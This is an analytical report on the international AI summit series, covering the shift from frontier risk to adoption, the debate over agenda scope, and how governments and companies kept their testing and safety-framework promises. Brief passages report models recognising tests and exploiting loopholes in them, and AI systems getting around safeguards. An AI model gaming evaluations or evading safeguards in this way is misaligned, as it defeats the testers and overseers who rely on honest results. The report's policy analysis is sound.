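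The Trump administration could have influenced the Paris summit only at the very end. It had been in office for ten days when the organisers dated their draft statement, which was almost identical to the final text. The draft also emphasised diversity, inclusivity and sustainability, which led Transformer to predict, correctly, that the United States would not sign.

There is one report of direct pressure. According to RUSI, the Times reported during the summit that the United States had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If so, the demands had little effect. The final statement mentions the UN General Assembly and covers AI's energy use and sustainability. It leaves out existential risk, but so did the draft of 30 January, and Bouverot thought the subject unnecessary regardless of American pressure.

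American influence on the New Delhi declaration is more plausible, because Indian negotiators had a year to take account of Vance's speech and the United States' refusal to sign in Paris. The declaration has no "risk" words and no reference to global governance, and the United States endorsed it. This is consistent with an effort to win American support, but only drafts from before February 2026 could show whether India removed such language for that reason or never included it.

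The change of administration did alter the public position of the United States, the world's leading AI power. In 2023 it had endorsed a text about catastrophic harm, but by 2026 its delegate was describing attention to risk as an obstacle to progress. Any governments that wanted to return to the Bletchley Park agenda now had much less reason to expect American help.

### Countries that fear being left out

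A government whose hospitals lack reliable internet can reasonably rank access to AI above frontier safety, because exclusion from AI is already a problem for it, while an attack with an AI-designed pathogen is a possible future one. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune. CEPA noted that many speakers in New Delhi emphasised affordable computing power and investment in skills.

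Kratsios accepted much of this diagnosis. He said developing countries were falling behind and faced two barriers that rich countries did not: the cost of AI infrastructure and a shortage of the technical skill to use it. In response, he offered American programmes, including loans and other finance for importing American AI, a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers within the Peace Corps, and an initiative to help local companies build on American technology. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* quotes him as saying that every country would want to "chart their own AI destiny".

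Brookings observed that Kratsios had taken into account other countries' widespread demand for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that they control themselves. On this reading, American officials were responding to existing demand. They were also promoting American exports, as the title of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) shows. Kratsios defined sovereignty as owning and using the best technology available, which he considered American.

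Others in New Delhi used the word differently. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, argued that every government and hospital using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier could withdraw its service. Mensch sells an alternative to American models, so the argument suits his business. But Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report on AI safety, also told Fortune that countries without a trustworthy partner should prepare a "Plan B". Wider access is partly a way of managing the risk of dependence, though the declarations present it as an opportunity.

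Poorer countries' demand for access to AI does not explain the timing of the shift well on its own. They already lacked computing power in 2023, and the governments at Bletchley Park welcomed help for them that year. Their need had more effect once they gained power over the agenda. South Korea made inclusivity a formal aim in 2024, and India, which shared the need for access, co-chaired the 2025 summit and wrote the programme in 2026.

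This demand also doesn't explain why the declaration had to leave out severe risks. A country can want cheap computing power and also want the companies that supply its models to test them. In New Delhi, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that participants were discussing risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors, but that the official outcome did not include these subjects. Brakel campaigns on extreme risks and was probably talking to people who shared that interest, but his account is still a reason not to treat the declaration as a full record of participants' concerns.

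### Critics of the Bletchley Park agenda

Some people who were not enthusiastic about rapid deployment still welcomed the change because they thought talk of extinction and runaway machines had distracted governments from jobs, discrimination and the power of large companies. Many participants at Bletchley Park had already asked for more attention to existing harms, so the timing fits this explanation.

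In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, academics at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called the Paris text "a welcome shift away from the 'AI safety' rhetoric" about existential threats. But they thought the summit had missed an opportunity for global governance, so they wanted governments to address different harms without doing less.

eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development led by the UN's trade body UNCTAD, published a more cheerful analysis. It praised the summit for turning from speculative long-term risks to jobs, consumer protection and the public good, and singled out the call in the statement for "avoiding market concentration". The article even quotes Vance's remark about large companies and safety rules with approval. Critics of big technology firms and a government determined to defend those firms abroad thus shared an argument against the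 Bletchley Park agenda, although they wanted very different things in its place.

If these critics had been the main cause, the later summits should have acted more firmly on the harms they cared about. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text contains much firm action on those harms, and according to RUSI, discussion of current harms in Paris was "notably muted". Dissatisfaction with Bletchley Park helps explain why hosts broadened the agenda, and it gave them a respectable reason to do so, but it cannot explain why they then did so little about the harms the critics had named.

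### Companies and competition

Evidence of direct lobbying over the summits' agendas is thin. On 3 March, three weeks after the summit, Richards (2025) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that Vance's speech was "a much-needed paradigm shift" and matched the Chamber's own goals. The article shows that organised business liked the result, but not that business caused it. Evidence of that would be a record of a company asking for a different agenda and of officials acting on the request.

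Companies might have lobbied either way on safety rules, opposing them because they cost money or favouring them because smaller rivals would find them harder to meet. Vance suspected large companies of favouring them for that reason. Several of these companies had published safety policies for the Bletchley Park summit and made further promises in Seoul, so the risk agenda had not driven them away.

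Competition between governments was much more visible. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) describes the Paris summit's attention as having turned "almost exclusively" to competition, with tension between the United States and the EU over regulation and an announcement of billions in European funding. But the evidence is mostly from early 2025, when France had already been planning an "Action" summit for at least eight months, so rivalry probably explains the mood at the summit better than it explains the summit's name.

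#### A study of what AI executives wrote

The most systematic evidence on commercial opinion comes from *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025). Pérez-Urbina, a Cambridge researcher, wanted to measure how far influential people in AI express the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", the study's name for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina began with 19 chief executives, technology chiefs and investors and selected the seven who had written most substantially on AI or technology and society: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. The study covers two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025.

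Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences, for example as presenting technology as the engine of progress or as acknowledging a risk. The next step was to count the labels per 1,000 words, give some of them double weight, and add up a "pro" score and an "anti" score for each text. Two measures follow from these:

- Adherence is the pro score minus the anti score.
- Balance is the smaller of the two scores divided by their sum, so it runs from 0 (entirely one-sided) to 0.5 (evenly divided).

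A text with a pro score of 10 and an anti score of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. It leans towards trust in technology but includes some of the opposing view.

Five of the seven authors had a higher adherence score in their later text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai, the head of Google, wrote a balanced and slightly critical article in 2020 and a strongly favourable one in 2025. But the most critical texts also date from late 2023 onwards, so Pérez-Urbina describes the change as a polarisation as well as a general rise. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged risks but then managed, justified or resolved them in a way that favoured technology. The exception was a manifesto in which Andreessen acknowledged no risks.

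The study is good evidence that these executives' published arguments changed, and its rules for choosing texts make it harder to pick convenient quotations. But two texts per person are too few to establish a trend. The selection also excludes speeches and social media posts, so Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis are missing, and everyone included works in an industry centred on the United States. Pérez-Urbina states these limits and does not claim that the texts influenced governments.

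The measure also differs from the contrast between risk and opportunity. Under the scoring rules, proposing a technical solution to a danger counts as trust in technology, while proposing a law counts against it. An executive who wrote at length about testing models for dangerous abilities could therefore score as an enthusiast.

The dates fit poorly with the idea that executives led and governments followed. Of the four most favourable texts the study highlights, only Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 appeared before France renamed its summit. Altman's and Khosla's texts date from September 2024, and Pichai's from February 2025.

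Two of the 14 texts were written for the summits. Amodei's, the most critical in the collection, consisted of prepared remarks on safety policy for Bletchley Park. Pichai's was about the Paris summit, which he presented as the start of a golden age of innovation. Executives tend to address the subject their host has chosen, so the summits' new agenda may explain some of the change in their writing.

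### Where the evidence runs out

The documents are strongest on France, where the new title, the envoy's reasons and the industrial policy all predate the American election, and weaker on Seoul. Innovation and inclusivity were on the agenda by May 2024, but it is unclear whether South Korea or Britain proposed them, or whether other governments made them a condition of attending. This gap is important because Seoul was the first summit to broaden the agenda.

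It is also unclear how far the emphasis would have moved without Trump. France would almost certainly have held much the same summit, because it had planned it while Biden was president. A different American government might have pressed India to keep some reference to severe risks, since the United States had accepted such language at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

Events may have mattered as much as strategy. Between the first summit and the Paris one, no AI disaster forced leaders to return to the subject of risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested in 2025 that a major security incident could make governments take the risks more seriously again. In September 2026, after AI systems had exploited real vulnerabilities, the EU and 20 countries called for control of frontier models, even though the same American administration was still in office.

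## Should the summits concentrate on the most advanced systems or cover AI as a whole?

This argument combines two separate choices: which subjects a summit covers and which governments take part. Ten countries or a hundred could meet to discuss either frontier AI alone or wider uses of AI, such as in schools and hospitals. But people who want a narrow agenda usually want a small group too, while people who want a broad one want more countries to take part. The best-developed compromise, from Velasco and colleagues, would run two parallel tracks. It would protect time for frontier AI, which the last two summits failed to do, but a small group of governments would control that track and decide who joins it.

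### The case for a narrow agenda

Before the Paris summit, Velasco argued in *The AI Summit Series* for a narrow agenda. Ministers and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, Davos, UNESCO's ethics forum and AI for Good to attend, so they will make time for another meeting only if it offers something different. Velasco thought this series did, because no other major forum focused on frontier AI and because companies took part closely enough to make promises of their own.

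Governments have since also addressed frontier AI outside the summit series. In September 2026 the EU and 20 countries called for control of frontier models, and in November nine leaders and nine companies agreed on a common framework for evaluating them. A summit on AI as a whole now competes with the UN's Global Dialogue, while one limited to frontier AI competes with the coalitions governments form to address it.

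Supporters of a narrow agenda also think that small, focused groups agree faster. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues credit the early summits' focus with swift progress that may have saved years compared with building an institution first. They add that China regards itself as a founding member of only two AI forums, this summit series and the UN, and that the UN is poorly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers. Interviewed for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, Velasco asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development.

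The record only partly supports this. In Seoul, the larger group of ministers wrote more precisely about severe risks than the smaller group of leaders. A narrow agenda also doesn't reliably win the support of both the United States and China. The only two declarations they have both endorsed are Bletchley Park's, which was narrow, and New Delhi's, which was very broad.

A broad programme also makes it easy for a host to leave out the worst dangers and still fill the agenda. Stuart Russell called the omission of catastrophic risks from the Paris statement "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Before the New Delhi summit, Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried that its seven themes would dilute what Bletchley Park had started. He told Transformer that a good consultant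 would advise pushing one thing, or maybe two.

But France neglected catastrophic risk partly by choice, not only for lack of room on the agenda. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and a programme that left out any follow-up from companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. With that attitude, France could have ignored catastrophic risk even at a short summit on a single subject.

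Much of the published case for a narrow agenda comes from one circle of researchers. The Oxford memo led by Velasco has 30 authors, including Miailhe and four of the five people who wrote the article by Dennis and colleagues. Their agreement therefore counts for less than it would if the publications were independent. They do have inside knowledge, since Henry de Zoete, who co-wrote the memo, led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit.

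### The case for a broad agenda

The argument for covering AI as a whole dates back to the first summit, at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, delivered on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the leaders there, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-designed weapons and huge cyberattacks demand global action. But she also asked whether AI's harms are not existential for a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She wanted "safety" to cover everything from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

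These harms are serious, but Velasco and colleagues doubt that all of them need internationally coordinated action. Several of the remedies Harris announced were domestic, such as a programme for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals. A national regulator can discipline a health insurer, but it has much less power over a biased model built abroad, and most countries rely on foreign systems. Okolo and Raji point out that systems trained mainly on Western data often work badly elsewhere.

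Unequal access to AI can itself be a risk. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, as Okolo and Raji summarise it, sorts the risks of AI into four groups: environmental harm, problems within systems such as bias, structural risks, and threats to African values. The structural risks include unemployment and the gap in access to AI. An African minister who asks for a summit session on computing power is therefore raising a risk that the strategy recognises, though a participant in the Bletchley Park summit might see the same request as being about opportunity.

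African and Latin American governments already discuss these subjects at regional summits, as supporters of a narrow agenda can point out in response. But the governments and companies that control most of the chips and models don't make the decisions there, so a summit attended by the United States, China and the large developers is a better place to ask for access to them.

Some critics of the Bletchley Park agenda support much of its content. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) calls existential risk a distraction from the real dangers of advanced models. But the dangers MacCarthy lists include chemical and biological weapons made by non-experts and new kinds of cyberattack, both central worries at Bletchley Park. MacCarthy also praises government tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. The disagreement with the Bletchley camp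 is mostly about loss of control, which MacCarthy treats as far-fetched. That view was easier to defend in February 2025 than after September 2026, when leaders cited actual cases of AI systems getting around safeguards.

Another argument for breadth is that when a few countries write the rules, others are more likely to accept them reluctantly and enforce them weakly than to reject them outright. EU data protection law became a model for much of the world, although most countries had no part in drafting it. But Okolo and Raji also report complaints that it fits some countries' laws and economies badly and that poorer governments struggle to enforce it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) feared that governments would similarly accept security-focused AI rules to get access to the technology, even if those rules concentrated development in a few countries.

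Some safety specialists agree that the field has left poorer countries out. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that this was a flaw. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, planned to use the New Delhi summit to launch a Global South research network on AI safety. Governments don't have to choose between a narrow subject and a wide membership, since a network like that has both.

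### Growth first

The Trump administration rejects both agendas. In New Delhi, Kratsios complained that "risk-focused obsessions", such as climate or equity, become excuses for bureaucracy and centralisation. Many supporters of a broad agenda want to discuss climate and equity, so the growth-first camp is not their ally, although both were glad to move on from Bletchley Park.

The principle behind this view is "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to build and sell a technology without first proving it harmless. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praises Vance's Paris speech on these grounds.

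In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green take seriously Vance's argument that safety rules protect large companies, but they draw a different conclusion. If the worry is that a few companies dominate, governments should enforce competition law vigorously, and they doubt that the Trump administration will. Vance's argument also works better against broad regulation than against a narrow frontier agenda, because safety duties that apply only to developers of the most capable models fall mainly on companies that can afford them. A summit declaration can do damage only if governments then write it into law.

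Both sides use nuclear energy as an example. Kratsios treats it as a warning against fear. In the RUSI article, Campos and Touzet point instead to the 1955 Geneva conference, where countries shared technical knowledge so that they could use nuclear energy safely for civilian purposes. The conference drew attention to safety and led to a standing international forum in the middle of the Cold War. The two readings are compatible, since the conference was about spreading the technology as well as making it safe. Campos and Touzet suggest a similar new forum for AI if the summit series can't return to frontier risks.

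### Mostly display?

A fourth group thinks the choice of agenda matters little because summits are mainly for show. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Alanoca and Okolo write that the summit's best-remembered image was the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic failing to hold hands. They also cite the journalist Karen Hao, who spoke there, as warning that companies were taking control of words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". For example, a government may claim sovereignty while running essential services on a closed system that it cannot audit and that leaves it dependent on the supplier.

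If summits are for show, the serious work belongs in permanent bodies. DFRLab expected the UN's Global Dialogue to determine whether the principles discussed in New Delhi become enforceable standards. But permanent bodies can also be for show. Alanoca and Okolo note that almost half of the previous year's speakers at AI for Good, which a UN agency runs, came from technology companies.

A governance expert whom Transformer did not name argued that the series should survive so that governments have somewhere to meet if something goes badly wrong. The declarations of September and November 2026 weaken that argument, because they suggest that emergency meetings aren't hard to arrange without the series, at least among governments that already agree. A standing series would be more useful for bringing in governments that don't yet agree.

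Other reformers want the summits to be less performative. According to ICT4Peace, contributors to the Swiss consultation asked for practical tools that stay useful after the Geneva summit. Hickok and colleagues want civil society to shape the agenda from the bottom up. After the New Delhi summit, the non-profit Partnership on AI announced in *Building Momentum* that it would track what governments and companies had promised at each summit and hold regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss. An outside group needs no permission to start such a record, though it cannot compel governments to answer its questions.

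### Where the disagreement lies

Nearly everyone in this debate says that AI has large benefits and some real dangers. Three narrower questions divide them.

The answer depends partly on how near severe danger is. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser of the New Delhi summit, defended its breadth to Transformer by saying that the conversation had moved on and that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". That is evidence against predictions of a catastrophe within those two years, but it is weaker evidence about the next two, because the models have changed. A week before that article appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. A subject left out in New Delhi also has to wait sixteen months for the Geneva summit. Someone who thinks severe danger is decades away can accept that wait, but it is risky when AI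 is advancing as fast as it did in 2026.

People also disagree about whether trust and adoption support each other. Harris called the choice between protecting the public and advancing innovation a false one, and even Kratsios names a lack of trust as one of the main limits on American adoption. But Kratsios also said that a billion people, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States, use the leading American AI platforms, and they started without waiting for an international safety system. Trust probably matters more to a hospital or a bank, which has to answer for its mistakes, than to someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. If so, trust affects adoption most in the public services that supporters of broad deployment care about most, and the need for adoption gives the least support to work on rare catastrophes.

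Velasco argues that top representatives cannot engage deeply with several workstreams at one summit, so they will treat all of them superficially or neglect some. Seoul is a counterexample, because ministers there dealt with severe risks in detail despite the summit's two added aims. In New Delhi, the broadest summit so far, specialists still found time for safety. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report, and according to Brookings, civil society groups discussed how to test models whose abilities have outgrown the existing tests. But time ran short for leaders and ministers, who alone can make promises for their governments. A broad agenda limits their attention much more than that of specialists, so a reform has to reserve time at their level.

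### Two tracks, one summit

Velasco and colleagues published their proposal on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Its central idea is to divide each summit. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI and consist of a core group of countries, with the leading AI companies taking part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would explore how AI can serve the public interest and would be open to many more countries. The memo compares several ways of organising the series:

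| Decision | Options compared | Recommendation | Drawback the memo acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts | Fixed rotation, bidding, rotation between regions, joint hosting | Bidding within a region, with regions taking turns | Bidding favours rich countries |
| Who runs it | The host alone, a small continuing team, an independent office | A small continuing team alongside the host's staff | It needs steady funding |
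| Who takes part | The host's choice, fixed membership, a core group plus guests, everyone | Two tracks | A few powerful countries may dominate |
| Who sets the agenda | The host, parallel workstreams, three successive hosts, a steering committee | Three successive hosts plan together, with a committee of core countries | Large countries may dominate, and hosts lose some freedom |
| How often | Yearly with working groups, every six months, yearly with an interim meeting | Yearly with an interim meeting | It may create a two-tier system |

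Core countries would choose each host from among themselves two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would then plan together, much as three successive EU presidencies share a programme. A committee of core countries would keep a roadmap covering several years and set the Track 1 agenda, while the host would set the Track 2 agenda. The continuing team would handle logistics, keep records and make sure that promises carried over from one host to the next. Between summits, the core group would meet to review the science and prepare decisions for the leaders.

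In the memo, the committee sets the Track 1 agenda, but the host keeps "final authority" over what its summit produces. This leaves it unclear whose position would prevail if the committee wanted risk thresholds in the final text and the host didn't.

The paper called for governments to name the next three hosts within six months and to formalise participation within a year. Progress has been slower. In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the series still relied on host-driven agendas and a secretariat improvised for each summit, and they renewed the case for two tracks. The hosts are now known through 2028, which partly meets the recommendation on naming them in advance.

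### New Delhi under the two-track plan

Suppose governments had adopted the plan by early 2024, two years before the New Delhi summit. India is on the memo's provisional list of core members, so it could have bid to host. Officials and scientists from the core countries would have held their interim meeting in mid-2025. The continuing team would have brought a list of unfinished work, and near the top would have been the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

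India could have kept most of its programme, including the Expo, in Track 2, but the theme of secure and trusted AI would have been harder to place. Brazil and Japan co-chaired the working group on that theme, according to Transformer, but only Japan is on the core list. If Track 1 had taken over the group's work on frontier models, Brazil would have lost a leading role at the first summit in a Global Majority country.

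Velasco and colleagues also recommend concentrating political declarations on Track 1. Under that plan, the core group of fifteen countries and the EU would have written the summit's main political text, and it would have been about advanced AI. The other endorsers of the New Delhi declaration could have supported separate Track 2 initiatives but would have had no say in that text.

It might not have been much stronger. All fifteen countries and the EU endorsed the actual New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". The hosts planning together would have included France, which had just sidelined severe risks at the Paris summit, and India, whose organiser thought the conversation had moved on. The American government rejected global governance of AI altogether. A better procedure cannot create political will, which the memo itself describes as the main challenge.

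The plan would still have made it harder to drop a subject quietly. If thresholds had been on a standing agenda, governments would have had to agree on them, postpone them or reject them, and the continuing team would have recorded their decision. A smaller session might also have attracted more senior people. NBC News reported that neither the United States nor China sent its head of state to New Delhi. A team planning further ahead could at least have avoided a clash with the Lunar New Year.

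### A core group that chooses itself

The memo's criteria for joining Track 1 include a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts, and an "established or developing" regulatory framework. The memo links them with "and/or" and doesn't say how much each should count. A generous reading would admit Brazil and Kenya, which both had AI bills before their parliaments, according to Okolo and Raji. A strict reading might admit very few countries, since Transformer counts only the United States and China as capable of developing frontier models. The provisional list includes Spain and the Netherlands but not Brazil or Kenya, and the memo doesn't explain the cutoff.

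Earlier in the memo, Velasco and colleagues mention geographical diversity as a factor in choosing participants, but they leave it out of their proposed criteria. This undermines their hosting plan. Hosting is supposed to rotate between regions, but only core countries may bid, and none of them is in Africa or Latin America, so those regions would never host. The memo also says that host selection should favour neutral venues, yet Switzerland isn't a core country, so the Geneva summit could not take place under the plan as written.

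Members of the core group would also decide when to review the criteria, and their committee could propose guests for Track 2. They would have little reason to admit newcomers who might complicate their talks. The authors recognise that such a group could look elitist and suggest periodic reviews, but members would be reviewing their own group. Two of the authors worked at Google DeepMind when the memo came out, and the plan gives leading AI companies a place in Track 1 but offers civil society groups no equivalent place.

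The G7 and the G20 also chose their own members, and governments still take them seriously. Self-selection does little harm when members make promises only about what they will do themselves, such as testing the models that companies build on their territory, but it is much harder to defend when they decide for everyone, such as by setting conditions for other countries' access to the technology.

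Some of this would be fairly easy to fix. Opening the core group to every member of the network of AI safety institutes would bring in Kenya. Track 2 countries could elect a few members of Track 1 from regions without a seat, and could comment on Track 1's drafts before the leaders arrive. Dennis and colleagues suggested instead choosing two hosts for each summit, one a leading AI country and the other from outside that group. Britain and South Korea did something similar in 2024. Under the proposed rule, Switzerland could host in Geneva with a partner from the core group.

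## What have the summits produced, and were the promises kept?

The AI summits have led to government testing institutes, a roughly annual scientific report, and safety frameworks from at least twelve AI companies. Governments and companies usually kept promises that one organisation could carry out alone, such as founding an institute or publishing a document, but did much worse when many governments had to agree. The clearest failure is the shared risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul hoped to propose before the Paris summit. Some companies have also weakened their frameworks since publishing them.

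### Testing models before release

On the second day at Bletchley Park, leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of AI companies to discuss who should test new models. *Safety Testing* (2023), the summary by the UK government as host, records their view that assessing the risks of new models both before and after release is "critical". Governments planned to build up their own testing capacity, share results where this was safe, and work towards common standards "in due course".

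The only target with a date was for Britain's new AI Safety Institute to be ready for the models coming out in 2024. The summary does not require any company to hand over a model. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers did agree at the summit to allow testing before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the institute access.

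Access later improved. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that by 2026 the institute routinely tested advanced models before their release, although only because companies chose to allow it. That September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, but the institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

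In October, the American government dropped its request that AI developers not share models, according to The Business Times (*US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was confident that testing would continue, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (interview carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

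The American request was arguably compatible with what the leaders had agreed at Bletchley Park. The leaders gave the main role in testing to the governments of the countries where companies develop the models, and let those governments decide when sharing results was safe. Britain was never promised that it could test American models first. Its institute has gained more access than the agreement provided for, but it could lose that access again at short notice.

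### The institutes change their names

Other governments quickly copied the British institute. By the time of the Seoul summit, the United States, Japan and Singapore had their own, and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here’s what should happen next*. The statement of intent from Seoul was meant to connect these bodies. One reason was that specialists in different countries disagreed on basic terms, such as what counts as "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Without common terms and methods, one institute can't easily rely on another's results.

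The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the announcement from Britain's technology department (DSIT), credits the network with exchanging knowledge and helping members align their methods, but mentions no finished common standard.

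Two of the members had already renamed their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed part of its role. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for national security risks, but it also studies foreign AI systems and America's competitive position. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reports, citing Wired, that managers had told staff earlier that year to prioritize reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated.

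The American institute's consortium of outside organisations also dropped the word "safety" from its name in May 2026. Its new working groups still cover testing, risks, and chemical and biological security, so the name change did not end work on severe harm. The consortium's achievements are hard to judge. It had grown to about 280 members, but the agency had published no record of its meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

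### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio's team has published a report for every summit since Bletchley Park. The interim version came out for Seoul in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 before Paris, and the second and latest edition in February 2026 before New Delhi.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decide what to include. They review the evidence and make no policy recommendations. The countries listed for the panel include China and every other country that took part at Bletchley Park, except the United States.

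The second edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer covers bias, environmental effects, privacy or copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new UN scientific panel. The summits it serves were becoming broader, so the report is now closer to the original Bletchley Park agenda than they are.

Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Even when the promise to test models is kept, an institute with early access to a model can therefore learn less from it than it would have in 2023.

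A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks for them without human guidance. Governments that use the latest edition to prepare for a summit may be months behind on what AI can do.

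Supporting the report also does not commit a government to acting on it. In a foreword to the second edition, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were "still immature" and pointed to the report's material on dangerous capability thresholds, but the declaration his government negotiated that month has no thresholds.

### What AI companies promised in Seoul

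The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most specific promises in the series. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Each was to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would manage severe risks from its frontier models, before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, sets out what the companies agreed to do:

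- Assess risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, before and during its training.
- Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples.
- Explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, including by protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run the model.
- Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
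- Assign responsibility inside the company, and explain what part outsiders such as governments and researchers play in checking its work.

The thresholds had to be clear enough to tell whether a model had crossed them. Companies could change their approach as the science developed, provided they told the public and gave their reasons. They also promised to follow existing good practice, such as testing for severe threats and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

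#### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed up on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. They were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, according to MLex (2025). That brought the number of signatories to twenty.

No government published a check on who had met the deadline, so the evidence comes from non-profit groups. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the published documents called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version includes ten of the original sixteen companies, though xAI had published only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing of the kind. The list has no publication dates,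 but it suggests that at most ten of the original companies met the deadline.

The promise required more than publishing a document. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the sixteen companies had failed to meet every part of it, including Meta and xAI, which had each published one. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The group is a critic of the industry and its grades involve judgement, but *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency ITU, also refers to its tracker when discussing the deadline.

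Progress since then has been slow. A later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* adds Nvidia and a finished framework from xAI, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty signatories. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until early June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published one.

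Some of the missing companies may have an excuse, because the commitments apply only to frontier models. Inflection, for example, could argue that it no longer builds any. Mistral and Z.ai would find that harder to argue, because the Future of Life Institute includes them among the world's nine leading developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also on that list, but they never signed the Seoul commitments.

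#### How good the frameworks are

The most detailed review comes from the non-profit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and some count more than others. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

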